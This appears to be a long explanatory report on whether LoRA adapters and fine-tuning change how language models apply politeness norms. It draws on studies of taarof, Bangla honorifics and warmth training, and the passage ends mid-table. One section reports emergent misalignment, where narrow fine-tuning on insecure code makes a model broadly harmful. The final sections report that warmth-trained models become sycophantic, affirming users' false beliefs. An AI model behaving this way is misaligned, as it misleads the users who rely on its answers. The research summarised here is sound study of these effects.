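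Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They compared base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, the similarity between the two versions' internal states stayed above 0.98 out of 1 until layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the team did its own fine-tuning, the weights near the output also changed most.

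Their own adapter experiment shows, however, that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. They divided each model into five blocks of layers and trained adapters on different blocks, keeping the number of trained weights nearly constant. OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% on maths problems with an adapter on the second block alone, compared with 28% with adapters on all layers. Middle blocks also gave the best results in larger models. When they divided the 13-billion-weight model into ten blocks, its accuracy on a test of toxic language was 47.7% with an adapter on the fifth block and 38.2% with one on the last.

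Counting from the input, the second of five blocks in a 32-layer model covers roughly layers 7 to 13. Laubrock found that the change in authorship judgements built up over layers 1 to 14 of the same OLMo 2 model, so the two studies agree more closely than they appear to from their summaries. They also measured similarity differently. Zhao and colleagues averaged the states over all the tokens in a text, which would miss a change confined to the few tokens after the text. Laubrock measured the text and the tokens after it separately, and found that the states for the text were nearly unchanged but the state that produces the answer was considerably different.

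Zhao and colleagues also swapped layers, but this changed accuracy on a test of general knowledge by no more than 0.003. SFT had probably altered those scores too little for a swap to show where the change was. An experimenter interested in politeness should first find requests for which the adapter clearly changes the model's responses, before looking for the layers responsible.

### When a selected norm matters

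None of these studies tests politeness, so any conclusion about it is an inference. Most plausibly, an adapter usually selects among ways of making requests that the model could already produce, and changes which features of the situation determine which one it uses. The evidence suggests that fine-tuning can sometimes add something new, since Raghavendra and colleagues taught models new facts, and SFT changed how OLMo 2 represented negation.

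Even if an adapter only selects a norm the base model already had, that norm can affect every reply. Chen and colleagues reduced harmful answers from 66% to none by changing one layer, a difference few users would call minor. Similarly, even though the base model could already hint at errors, an adapter that made an assistant do so, as the first officers in the airline study preferred to, could make it less useful as a safety check.

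The distinction between adding and selecting matters for predicting what an adapter can do. Before training, an experimenter could fit a probe that predicts the listener's power from the base model's activations as it reads a scenario. If the probe succeeds but the model's requests don't vary with power, the adapter may only have to connect the existing representation of power to the requests, and a few well-chosen examples might be enough. If the probe fails on scenarios that people find clear, the adapter probably has to change the representation too. Refitting the probe after training would help show whether it did.

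## Does an adapter's small size limit how deep the change goes?

Even an adapter of rank one, the smallest standard size, has enough trained parameters to connect a model's representation of the listener's power to the wording of the model's requests.

### What one direction can do

An adapter adds the product $BA$ to a frozen matrix. At rank one, $A$ is a single row, $a$, and $B$ is a single column, $b$. Leaving out the scaling constant, the adapter changes the output for an input $x$ by

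$$\Delta W x = b\,(a \cdot x).$$

The number $a \cdot x$ measures how strongly one feature is present in the input, and $b$ is the direction in which the adapter pushes the output. The model runs this calculation for every token, so a rank-one adapter can push every word of every reply by any amount along $b$.

For a two-dimensional example, let the input be $x = (1, P)$, where $P$ is 0 for a friend and 1 for a manager. The two outputs are scores for how soft the request is and how much explanation comes with it. The original matrix ignores power and gives both listeners the same scores:

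$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Adapter | $a$ | $b$ | Output for a friend | Output for a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Uniform | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Power-sensitive | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The uniform adapter shifts the default, and the power-sensitive one changes the context weighting. Both have rank one and the same number of trained values, so rank does not determine the kind of change. That depends on $a$, which is learned from the training examples.

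What a rank-one adapter cannot do is change the two outputs independently. Suppose the aim is to explain more to everyone but soften requests only to the manager. The correction would have to be

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank two, because neither row is a multiple of the other. In a real model this limit is looser, since there are hundreds of matrices, each can have its own adapter, and the steps between them are not linear. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company, puts the size of a rank-one adapter for the whole of Llama-3.1-8B at about 3 million numbers.

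### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Whether an adapter can match full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, depends largely on how much the model has to learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, searching for the best learning rate for each method. After training on about 110,000 programming exercises with answers, adapters of rank 16 and 64 solved 35.8% and 41.7% of test problems, while a rank-256 adapter solved 49.8%, as many as full fine-tuning. When they trained on billions of tokens of raw code instead, no adapter matched full fine-tuning. The best one needed 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning had done with 4 billion.

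Chat needed less capacity. On a popular mixture of conversations and other assistant tasks, even low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning in conversation quality. This is the closest of these comparisons to politeness, but a general chat score is weak evidence about who gets which kind of request.

Thinking Machines found a similar boundary on newer models, with ranks from 1 to 512. On datasets for instruction following and reasoning, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning, while low-rank ones fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank. According to the article, an adapter works well until the dataset holds more information than the adapter can store. Thinking Machines estimates that memorising text takes about 1 bit per token and cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. By these figures, 2,000 example requests of 50 tokens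 each would take about 100,000 bits to memorise, and a rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could store about 6 million, or 60 times as much. Both estimates are rough, but the 100,000 bits are probably more than the adapter needs, because a model can follow a norm without memorising the examples.

LoRA still sometimes performs slightly worse than full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison on more than 100 tasks in which LoRA scored 1.96 points lower on average. That comparison used T5-base, an older and much smaller model.

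Two models can also reach the same score through different changes. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. Singular vectors are the directions along which a matrix acts, ranked by how much it amplifies them. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing directions, while LoRA often added strong new ones unlike any of the originals. The team called these new directions intruder dimensions.

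These new directions affected what the model forgot more than what it learned. In one Llama model trained on maths, the team scaled the strongest intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its size. Accuracy on the maths test fell by 0.1%, while the damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text shrank by a third. An adapter for politeness could likewise have side effects that its politeness score doesn't measure.

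LoRA nevertheless usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. After training on the programming exercises, Biderman and colleagues' rank-64 model averaged 50.9% on tests of common sense and school science, against 41.4% for the fully fine-tuned one. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes a related finding, that LoRA shifts the probabilities of individual tokens less during instruction tuning. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a model on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, intruder dimensions accumulated and the model lost its earlier skills faster than with full fine-tuning. Training a second politeness adapter on top of a merged first one probably carries the same risk.

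### Fitting the wording but missing the rule

Adapters did much worse in an experiment where the right next step depended on the conversation so far. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) drew flowcharts for booking a trip, solving a Zoom problem and handling an insurance claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote conversations that followed the charts. The team trained Qwen models on the conversations alone, so the models had to infer the procedure. They then tested each model on 200 scenarios with simulated customers, and Claude scored the results from 1 to 5.

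On the travel task, the fully fine-tuned model scored 4.11 for following the procedure, and the model with a rank-32 adapter scored 2.54. The adapter model reached the end of 99% of its conversations, but often by skipping steps or missing information. Yet it predicted the wording of unseen conversations better, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89 for the fully fine-tuned model. A low loss on held-out text is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a norm. For example, an adapter trained on office emails could predict polite phrases well without capturing which colleagues should receive them.

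Dennis and colleagues blame the adapters' rank. They calculated that the best possible rank-128 approximation of the weight changes from full fine-tuning would capture only 43% to 51% of their squared size. Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning makes high-rank changes, but noted that a low-rank solution might still exist.

The scores also count against this explanation, because they fell from 2.54 at rank 32 to 2.10 at rank 128, although a rank-128 adapter can represent everything a rank-32 one can. A lack of capacity cannot cause that drop, but poorly chosen training settings can. The team used one learning rate for every rank. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), a study of adapters that store the contents of documents, found that larger ranks need a lower learning rate, and that failing to lower it can look like a lack of capacity.

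When GPT-4.1 judged the same conversations instead, the average gap between full fine-tuning and rank-32 adapters fell from 1.7 to 0.86 points on travel and from 2.17 to 0.85 on insurance. Full fine-tuning still scored higher in every comparison, so rules that depend on the situation may well be harder for adapters to learn than phrasing is. But a politeness norm with three variables is much simpler than the travel flowchart, which had 86 routes through it.

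### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also affect far more than its examples cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. They call this emergent misalignment.

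A very small adapter is enough to produce the effect. Betley and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in 2025 with a single rank-1 adapter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also produced it in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, using adapters of rank 1 and rank 32 trained on risky financial advice.

One direction may have such broad effects because many kinds of harmful behaviour share internal features, so strengthening one feature strengthens all of those behaviours. Betley and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, but several studies they cite support it. They also found the effect in a base model, so it does not require assistant training. This fits the view that an adapter mostly selects among behaviours the model learned in pretraining, which would also explain why training so few parameters is enough.

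The same insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for it, for instance to use in teaching. By analogy, training a model on "Pass me the hammer" from someone up a ladder could have a different effect from training it on the same words without context.

Surface features of the data, such as answer length, matter too. Rao and colleagues trained their model on risky advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice did not bring them back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

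Emergent misalignment shows that a small adapter can change a model's behaviour widely, but a wide change can still be crude. A model that becomes more harmful on many topics has undergone something like a default shift. None of these tests measured whether the model treated a manager differently from a friend.

### A dial for politeness

One study did train adapters for politeness. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, trained one rank-32 adapter for Llama 2 7B on polite text and another on impolite text. They then mixed the two in varying proportions:

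$$W_m = W + m\,B_+A_+ + (1-m)\,B_-A_-.$$

At $m = 0$ the model uses only the impolite adapter, and at $m = 1$ only the polite one. For each setting, the model continued 1,000 story openings, and a classifier estimated how likely each continuation was to be polite. The score rose linearly with $m$. Adjusting $m$ also worked somewhat outside this range, to about −1 and 2, but the text deteriorated beyond those values.

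Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also trained adapters for formality, simplicity, sentiment and humour. When they mixed all five attributes, adjusting the setting for one usually had little effect on the others. The exceptions came when a correlated adapter had a large share of the mixture. They suggest that some attributes may be hard to separate, since more polite text might always be more formal.

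The polite and impolite adapters were also farther from the others, on average, than any other pair. This might suggest that politeness requires an unusually deep change, but the geometry has a simpler explanation. If $u$ and $v$ are the changes that two adapters make to the weights, the squared distance between them is

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\,u \cdot v.$$

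Most of the adapters were nearly at right angles to each other, which makes the last term small, so an adapter is far from the rest mainly because its own change is large. A large change could result from more training steps or a less familiar kind of text, and in the earlier experiments on layers, size was a poor guide to importance.

A smooth dial could reflect either a shift in the default or a changed norm. In the two invented pairs of adapters below, the log-odds of a direct request change steadily as the dial turns. The percentages show the share of requests that are direct.

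| Dial | Pair 1: friend | Pair 1: manager | Pair 1: average | Pair 2: friend | Pair 2: manager | Pair 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impolite ($m=0$) | 88% | 88% | 88% | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| Halfway ($m=0.5$) | 62% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| Polite ($m=1$) | 27% | 5% | 16% | 18% | 8% | 13% |

In Pair 1, the gap between friend and manager grows from 0 to 2 in log-odds, so the dial changes the context weighting. In Pair 2, the gap stays at 1 and only the default moves. A politeness score for story continuations gives only an average, and the averages are almost the same, so the score can hardly distinguish the two pairs. A default shift is more likely in the real experiment because the training text was sorted by politeness, not by who was speaking to whom.

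An application could still use such a dial to adapt to the listener, by turning it up whenever the user writes to a manager. The rule about managers would then be in the application's code, not in the adapter.

### What limits depth in practice

For a few thousand example requests, rank is probably not the main limit. *Data Quality over Capacity* found that once rank is adequate, data quality matters more. In that study, the necessary rank roughly doubled each time the number of documents doubled. But documents full of separate facts should need a higher rank than one rule that covers thousands of requests.

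The training objective can make a much larger difference. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion weights to 91% on school maths problems by training only 13 numbers. With SFT, the update had to be 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. According to Thinking Machines, such differences arise because a reward supplies only about 1 bit per attempt, while SFT makes the model fit every token of the example. Qwen2.5's pretraining had also included data that improves its maths, so training the 13 numbers probably drew on skills the model already had.

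Rewarding a model for choosing a suitable strategy might therefore change its politeness with a much smaller adapter than imitation would need, since imitation also has to fit the topics and vocabulary of the examples. DPO may fall in between, because each label carries at most 1 bit but the loss uses every token of both replies. No one appears to have compared the three objectives on requests.

If every request in the training data is addressed to a manager, the data fit both a rule of speaking the same way to everyone and a rule of adjusting to the listener's power. Only examples from varied situations can separate the two rules, so adding a few requests to friends will help more than adding another ten thousand to managers. A higher adapter rank or a better training objective can't make up for the missing variety.

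An experimenter could test this by training adapters of rank 1, 16 and 256 on the same requests, tuning the learning rate separately for each. If the slope for power stays flat at every rank but steepens once the examples include friends as well as managers, the change was limited by the variety of the data rather than the size of the adapter.

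## Can an adapter teach a politeness norm the model does not follow?

Varied training examples help only if they can teach an adapter a rule the model did not already follow. The best evidence that they can comes from a study of taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. People who observe taarof make offers they may not mean, refuse things they want and play down compliments, often over several turns. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time." The driver expects the passenger to insist on paying, so a passenger who says thank you and gets out has misunderstood. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models follow such conventions, then trained adapters on them. Their study helps show how deep the change goes because the right and wrong replies can be equally courteous but differ in what the speaker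 does.

### How models handle taarof without training

The team collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote role-play scenarios for them. Each scenario gives a place, roles for the user and the model, some background and the user's opening line. It also includes a note, hidden from the model, on the reply that Persian manners call for. GPT-4 wrote two variants of each original scenario, and five native speakers reviewed the full set of 450, called TaarofBench.

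About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. In one, a boss gets up to pour coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. In the other 30%, taarof would be out of place. For example, an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the CEO. Refusing would seem disrespectful. Both scenarios involve an offer of a drink at work, so a model that always refuses will get the second one wrong.

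GPT-4 also judged the replies. It read the scenario, the reply and the note on what was expected, and answered yes or no. It agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. For comparison, the team gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups.

| Respondents | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
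| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on Persian text. All are from 2024, so current models may do better. These five scored about as well as people with no Iranian background, who sometimes took the ritual literally. One such person replied "Excuse me? I said no!" to a host who offered a piece of chocolate and said "I won't take no for an answer."

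The models' failures were rarely rude. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of them fitted the norm. In one scenario, a co-worker offers to share their lunch, and Llama 3 answered, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." This reply broke the norm because the speaker accepted at once, a fault that counting softeners would not detect.

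Some of these failures occurred because the model had partly learned the norm but did not use it. When the team translated the scenarios into Persian, accuracy where taarof was expected rose by 33.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 32.0 for DeepSeek V3, 25.2 for Claude, 12.8 for Llama 3 and 11.0 for Dorna. Leaving "in Iran" out of the English scenarios lowered Llama 3's score by 11.7 points but made little difference to the larger models. Training on more Persian text alone did not help, since Dorna, which was built from Llama 3, scored 40.7% in English, slightly below Llama 3.

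### Training Llama 3 on 532 examples

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to improve Llama 3 8B, in these steps:

1. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing and used the other 345 for training. All variants of an original stayed on the same side, so the model never trained on a near copy of a test scenario.
2. They collected the five models' replies to training scenarios, labelled as fitting or not, and added good and bad replies that GPT-4 had written and they had filtered by hand. This gave 532 labelled examples.
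3. For SFT, they trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for ten passes through the data, using only fitting replies.
4. For DPO, they trained another LoRA adapter for three passes, using scenarios paired with one fitting and one unfitting reply.
5. As a comparison without training, they put 12 examples in the original model's prompt, one for each topic in the benchmark.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Test: taarof expected | Test: out of place | Training: taarof expected |
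|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.2% | 63.0% | 39.4% |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 57.6% | | |
| SFT adapter | 59.0% | 77.8% | 93.5% |
| DPO adapter | 79.5% | 70.4% | 68.4% |

Judging by the percentages, the test set had 78 scenarios where taarof was expected and 27 where it was out of place. Of the 78, the original model got 29 right, the model prompted with twelve examples 45, the SFT model 46 and the DPO model 62. SFT therefore beat prompting by one scenario and DPO beat it by 17.

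These counts overstate the amount of independent evidence. Because the variants stayed together, the 78 scenarios come from about 26 originals and the 27 from about 9. The margin of error on the DPO score is about ±9 points if all 78 scenarios are independent, and about ±16 if variants of the same original always succeed or fail together. The DPO model scored close to the native speakers' 81.8%, but the speakers answered a different selection of scenarios, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

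### Memorising, selecting and learning

The SFT model was right in 93.5% of its training scenarios but only 59.0% of new ones, so much of what it learned must have been specific to the scenarios it had seen. Ten passes over a few hundred examples give a model many chances to memorise replies, and the SFT objective rewards memorising them. On new scenarios, training barely improved on the prompt's results, so SFT probably selected behaviour that the original model could already produce.

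The DPO model showed no such gap. It did 11 points better on new scenarios than on its training scenarios, though with so few originals the difference could easily be chance. Whatever it learned applied to situations it had not seen. A short prompt recovered 16 of the 33 scenarios that DPO gained over the original model, about half the improvement. The other half could be new behaviour, or behaviour that a longer or better prompt would also have brought out.

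DPO has an advantage here that follows from its loss. Suppose that both replies to the taxi driver begin "That's very kind", after which the better one continues "but please let me pay" and the worse one "thank you so much". SFT spends part of its training on the shared opening, but DPO doesn't. With $\Delta$ again for the shift in log-probability, $s$ for the opening and $c_w$ and $c_l$ for the two continuations,

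$$\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) = [\Delta(s) + \Delta(c_w \mid s)] - [\Delta(s) + \Delta(c_l \mid s)] = \Delta(c_w \mid s) - \Delta(c_l \mid s).$$

The opening cancels, so the loss depends only on the part where the passenger insists on paying or doesn't. When most wrong replies are courteous, this focuses training on the choice that makes them wrong.

But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because the team also used different software and settings for SFT and DPO. The SFT run made ten passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001, while the DPO run made three at about half that rate. An SFT run that stopped after two or three passes might have memorised less and done better on new scenarios.

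### Did the model "internalize" taarof?

Gohari Sadr and colleagues write that their methods "help models internalize the core cultural principles" behind taarof. The best support for this claim comes from the 27 scenarios where taarof is out of place. The original model got 17 of them right, the DPO model 19 and the SFT model 21. A model that had learned only to refuse and insist would have done worse than the original.

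We can also read the same scores as a change in how much context affects the model's use of taarof. If we assume that the mistakes in scenarios where taarof was out of place were all unwanted taarof, as most probably were, the scores show how often each version of the model performed taarof where it was expected and where it was not.

| Version | Taarof where expected | Taarof where out of place | Gap in log-odds |
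|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.2% | 37.0% | 0.01 |
| SFT adapter | 59.0% | 22.2% | 1.62 |
| DPO adapter | 79.5% | 29.6% | 2.22 |

The gap grew with either adapter, which a shift in the model's default would not explain. The model got better at distinguishing situations that call for taarof from those that don't. The original model's gap of almost zero is probably a quirk of the nine original scenarios in that part of the test. On the training scenarios its gap was 1.44, and DPO increased it to 2.56. That improvement is smaller but in the same direction, and it rests on more scenarios.

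"Internalize" is still too strong a word for the evidence. The test draws on about 150 original scenarios for 30 types of taarof, so nearly every type in it must also have appeared in training. The results therefore show that a model which has learned to decline a neighbour's invitation can also decline a professor's, but not that it could work out a convention it was never trained on, such as insisting that a friend keep a borrowed book a little longer. A stronger test would leave whole types out of training.

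Some of the replies that GPT-4 accepted also look like formulas. When a friend at a cinema offers to buy the popcorn, the DPO model insists on paying because "You're a guest in our home". This is the right act, but the reason belongs to a different scenario. In another case, a grandfather offers his grandchild the front seat of a car, and both the original model and the SFT model ask to sit in the back. GPT-4 rejected the original model's reply, which said it wanted to look at the countryside, but accepted the SFT model's more deferential reply, which said it didn't want to take his seat.

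A model can also do the right thing for a bad reason. Before any training, GPT-4o declined a woman's offer to share her lunch, saying that eating together was inappropriate "given our genders". Taarof calls for a polite refusal there whether a man or a woman makes the offer. A judge that only checks whether a reply meets the expectation cannot reliably distinguish such cases from real knowledge of the norm.

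The tuned models' remaining errors were mostly in scenarios that called for withholding something. Unlike refusing an offer, staying silent about a preference has no stock phrases for a model to learn. When a grandfather asked where the family should go on holiday, the expected reply was to let others speak first, but the DPO model suggested the Caspian Sea or Persepolis. An SFT model playing an employee with a seafood allergy welcomed the boss's sushi dinner and offered to find a "non-seafood sushi restaurant", though the norm was to withhold such preferences at first.

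Cues in the wording may also have helped. In two of the out-of-place scenarios that the team published, someone offers a "special" tea and a "special souvenir". If "special" is common in such scenarios, a model could learn to accept anything described that way. Offering it a special tea in an ordinary host's living room would show whether it had learned this.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues appear to have tested the tuned models only in English, on scenarios set in Iran, and with a single reply per scenario. The single-reply limit matters most for taarof, because a refusal is normally only the start of the exchange. A guest can correctly decline tea twice and then accept, but declining five times may offend the host. A few scenarios, such as the one with the insistent host, begin late in an exchange, but none tests whether the model can refuse and then accept in the same conversation.

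### A tone that ignores the listener

Taarof is harder to learn than a general manner of speaking, for which very few examples can be enough. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, trained models to answer factual questions in a conversational tone suited to voice assistants. They measured the tone with the Flesch reading-ease score, in which higher means easier:

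$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}.$$

An answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60. When a prompt asked for a conversational tone and a score above 60, 29.4% of GPT-4o mini's answers and 45.6% of GPT-4.1 mini's counted as conversational. After training on 100 examples, both models reached about 90%.

The result was less dependable for Llama 3.2 1B, which was trained with LoRA adapters. With 100 examples, it exceeded 90% only at the highest of three learning rates and with the original weights stored as 8-bit integers. Other settings gave between 23% and 77%. Training on 100 examples five times in batches of 32 updates the weights only about 20 times, so a low learning rate hardly changes the model. With 1,000 examples, all the 8-bit versions exceeded 90%. Marquardt and Brule suggest two reasons why lower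 precision helped, but call both speculative. Their sponsor, Restack, sells software for running such models, but they published their dataset, so others can check the result.

The score depends only on the length of words and sentences. "Close the window" scores about 91 and "Could you close the window?" about 100, so both count as conversational, and neither score would change if the listener were a judge. The experiment shows that a small adapter can quickly change a default that applies to everyone, but it does not test whether an adapter can change how the model weighs context.

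### Learning from human negotiators

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe and make non-binding alliances in private messages. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used LoRA and SFT to train three models on 18,420 turns of human dialogue, taken from stages of the game in which a player gained ground. Another language model then labelled each message for eight tactics, including apologies, compliments and reassurance.

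All three models moved slightly closer to the human mix of tactics. The model that began furthest from it, a version of Llama 3 distilled from a reasoning model, improved by 2.2% on one measure of distance, and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral improved by 0.7%. The models' use of rapport, compliments and apologies became more human-like than their use of reassurance and personal thoughts.

The models' vocabulary changed only slightly, and not always towards human use. Li and colleagues counted words connected with credibility, reasoning and emotion. Llama 3.1 8B moved closer to human use on credibility and reasoning and hardly changed on emotion. Magistral moved slightly closer on emotion and further away on the other two. The distilled model moved closer on reasoning but further away on credibility words, which it used about twice as often as people did. A model's mix of tactics can thus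 become more human while some of its wording becomes less so, which is the opposite of a change in surface phrasing alone.

Most words in a Diplomacy message are about fleets and provinces, so much of the training had little to do with conversational tactics. The measures also average over whole games, so they would not show whether a model had learned to apologise to an ally it had just betrayed but not to an enemy.

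### Attitudes and situations

The type of example affects how distinct the resulting norms are. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures, then tested every adapter on whether it could recognise text that each culture finds offensive. If the adapters have learned something specific, the Korean one should do best on the Korean test, the Greek one on the Greek test, and so on. The team measured this with

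$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}},$$

where $M_{ji}$ is the accuracy (as an F1 score) of culture $j$'s adapter on culture $i$'s test and $n$ is the number of cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 40 on the Korean test and the best adapter scores 50, Korea contributes 0.8. The measure is 1 when every culture's own adapter is the best one for it.

Adapters for Llama 3.1 8B trained only on answers to the World Values Survey, which asks questions such as how important family is in a person's life, scored 0.76. Adding descriptions of what people should do in particular situations raised the score to 0.89. The gains for Gemma and Qwen models were only 0.02 each, and adding Wikipedia articles as well brought Llama back to 0.76, so more cultural material is not always better. Part of the benefit of survey training was also unrelated to culture, because it cut the share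 of Llama's answers that were unusable from 21.2% to 10.8%. The adapters also had to classify text, not write it. Still, the Llama result is consistent with the taarof experiment, which suggests that examples of conduct in particular situations teach a norm better than general statements of what people value.

### Bangla and the word for "you"

Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* for elders, superiors and strangers, *tumi* for peers and acquaintances, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. In *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice*, Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 4,196 Bangla application letters and dialogues that each keep to the right level of formality throughout. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on it for four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Three experts in Bangla rated the results for structure, fluency and consistent use of honorifics.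 Each model's average score rose from about 2 out of 5 to more than 4.6.

We can learn little about honorifics from this large gain, because the original models often could not write the document. When asked for a leave application, Llama 3.2 3B produced fragments on unrelated subjects. The prompts also told the models to keep their honorifics consistent. Among larger models that had not been fine-tuned, a prompt that spelled out the required format raised the honorific rating from 2.15 to 3.50.

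Using one form of address consistently is also easier than choosing the right one. A model that says *apni* to everyone will write a consistent letter to a headmaster, even if it can't tell when another pronoun would be appropriate. Only 170 of the dataset's 2,008 topics are informal dialogues, and Shuvo and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset leans towards formal language.

Models already err in that direction. In *BanglaSocialBench*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, none of them specially trained, to choose a pronoun in 590 everyday scenarios. Most were too formal far more often than too familiar, and their mistakes were concentrated in informal settings and when an older person speaks to a younger one. Native speakers accepted two pronouns in 157 of the scenarios, but five of the six models whose probabilities the team could inspect typically put nearly all the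 probability on one. An adapter trained mainly on formal letters could make such a model more consistent but worse at talking to a child.

Sijan and colleagues propose adapters or DPO with contrasting pairs based on the errors they found. The taarof results make this promising, provided that the preferred response varies with the listener, using *tui* for a younger brother and *apni* for the brother's teacher.

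## Does training a manner of speaking change what the model says?

The taarof experiment used examples to teach a model what to do. Examples can also change only the tone of a reply, but training on them may still change what the model says. Correcting someone threatens their face, so people often soften a correction or keep quiet. A model that learns to sound kinder might start to do the same.

### Five models trained to sound warm

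Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this in four steps:

1. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They balanced these across six types, including factual questions, requests for advice and refusals.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning and facts. The team checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.
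3. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations with SFT. Four open models, with 8 to 70 billion weights, received rank-8 LoRA adapters. For GPT-4o they used OpenAI's own service, which updates every weight.
4. They compared each original model with its copy after two passes through the data, by which point the gain in warmth had mostly levelled off.

To score warmth, they used a metric called SocioT. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, computes how likely a reply $y$ is after a phrase such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said":

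$$\text{warmth}(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{friend}) - \log P(y \mid \text{stranger}).$$

A higher score means the reply reads more like something a friend would say. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer. But the metric may be a poor guide to finer differences. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested it on pairs of replies to the same question. It matched people's judgments of which reply was more empathetic only 31% of the time.

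The models then answered 125 questions on conspiracy theories and 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine. They wrote free-form replies, which GPT-4o marked against reference answers.

Every model made more errors after warmth training. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points in a regression that controlled for the task and the model. In an example from the University of Oxford's press summary, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, an original model was asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and answered that he killed himself in Berlin in 1945. The warm version called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and answered that many believe he did escape.

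### When the user is sad or mistaken

Ibrahim and colleagues also added remarks such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When the user admired the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

Brown and Levinson's formula partly fits this pattern. A user who looks up to the model has little power over it, so contradicting them should be less serious. But the formula also predicts a larger gap when users treated the model as a subordinate, and the gap didn't grow. The remarks for that condition were brief instructions such as "I need a quick answer on this one", which may not have conveyed much power.

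In another condition, the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy, which the team defined as affirming users' beliefs whether or not they are correct.

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports large differences between models that the averages do not show. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training.

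| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
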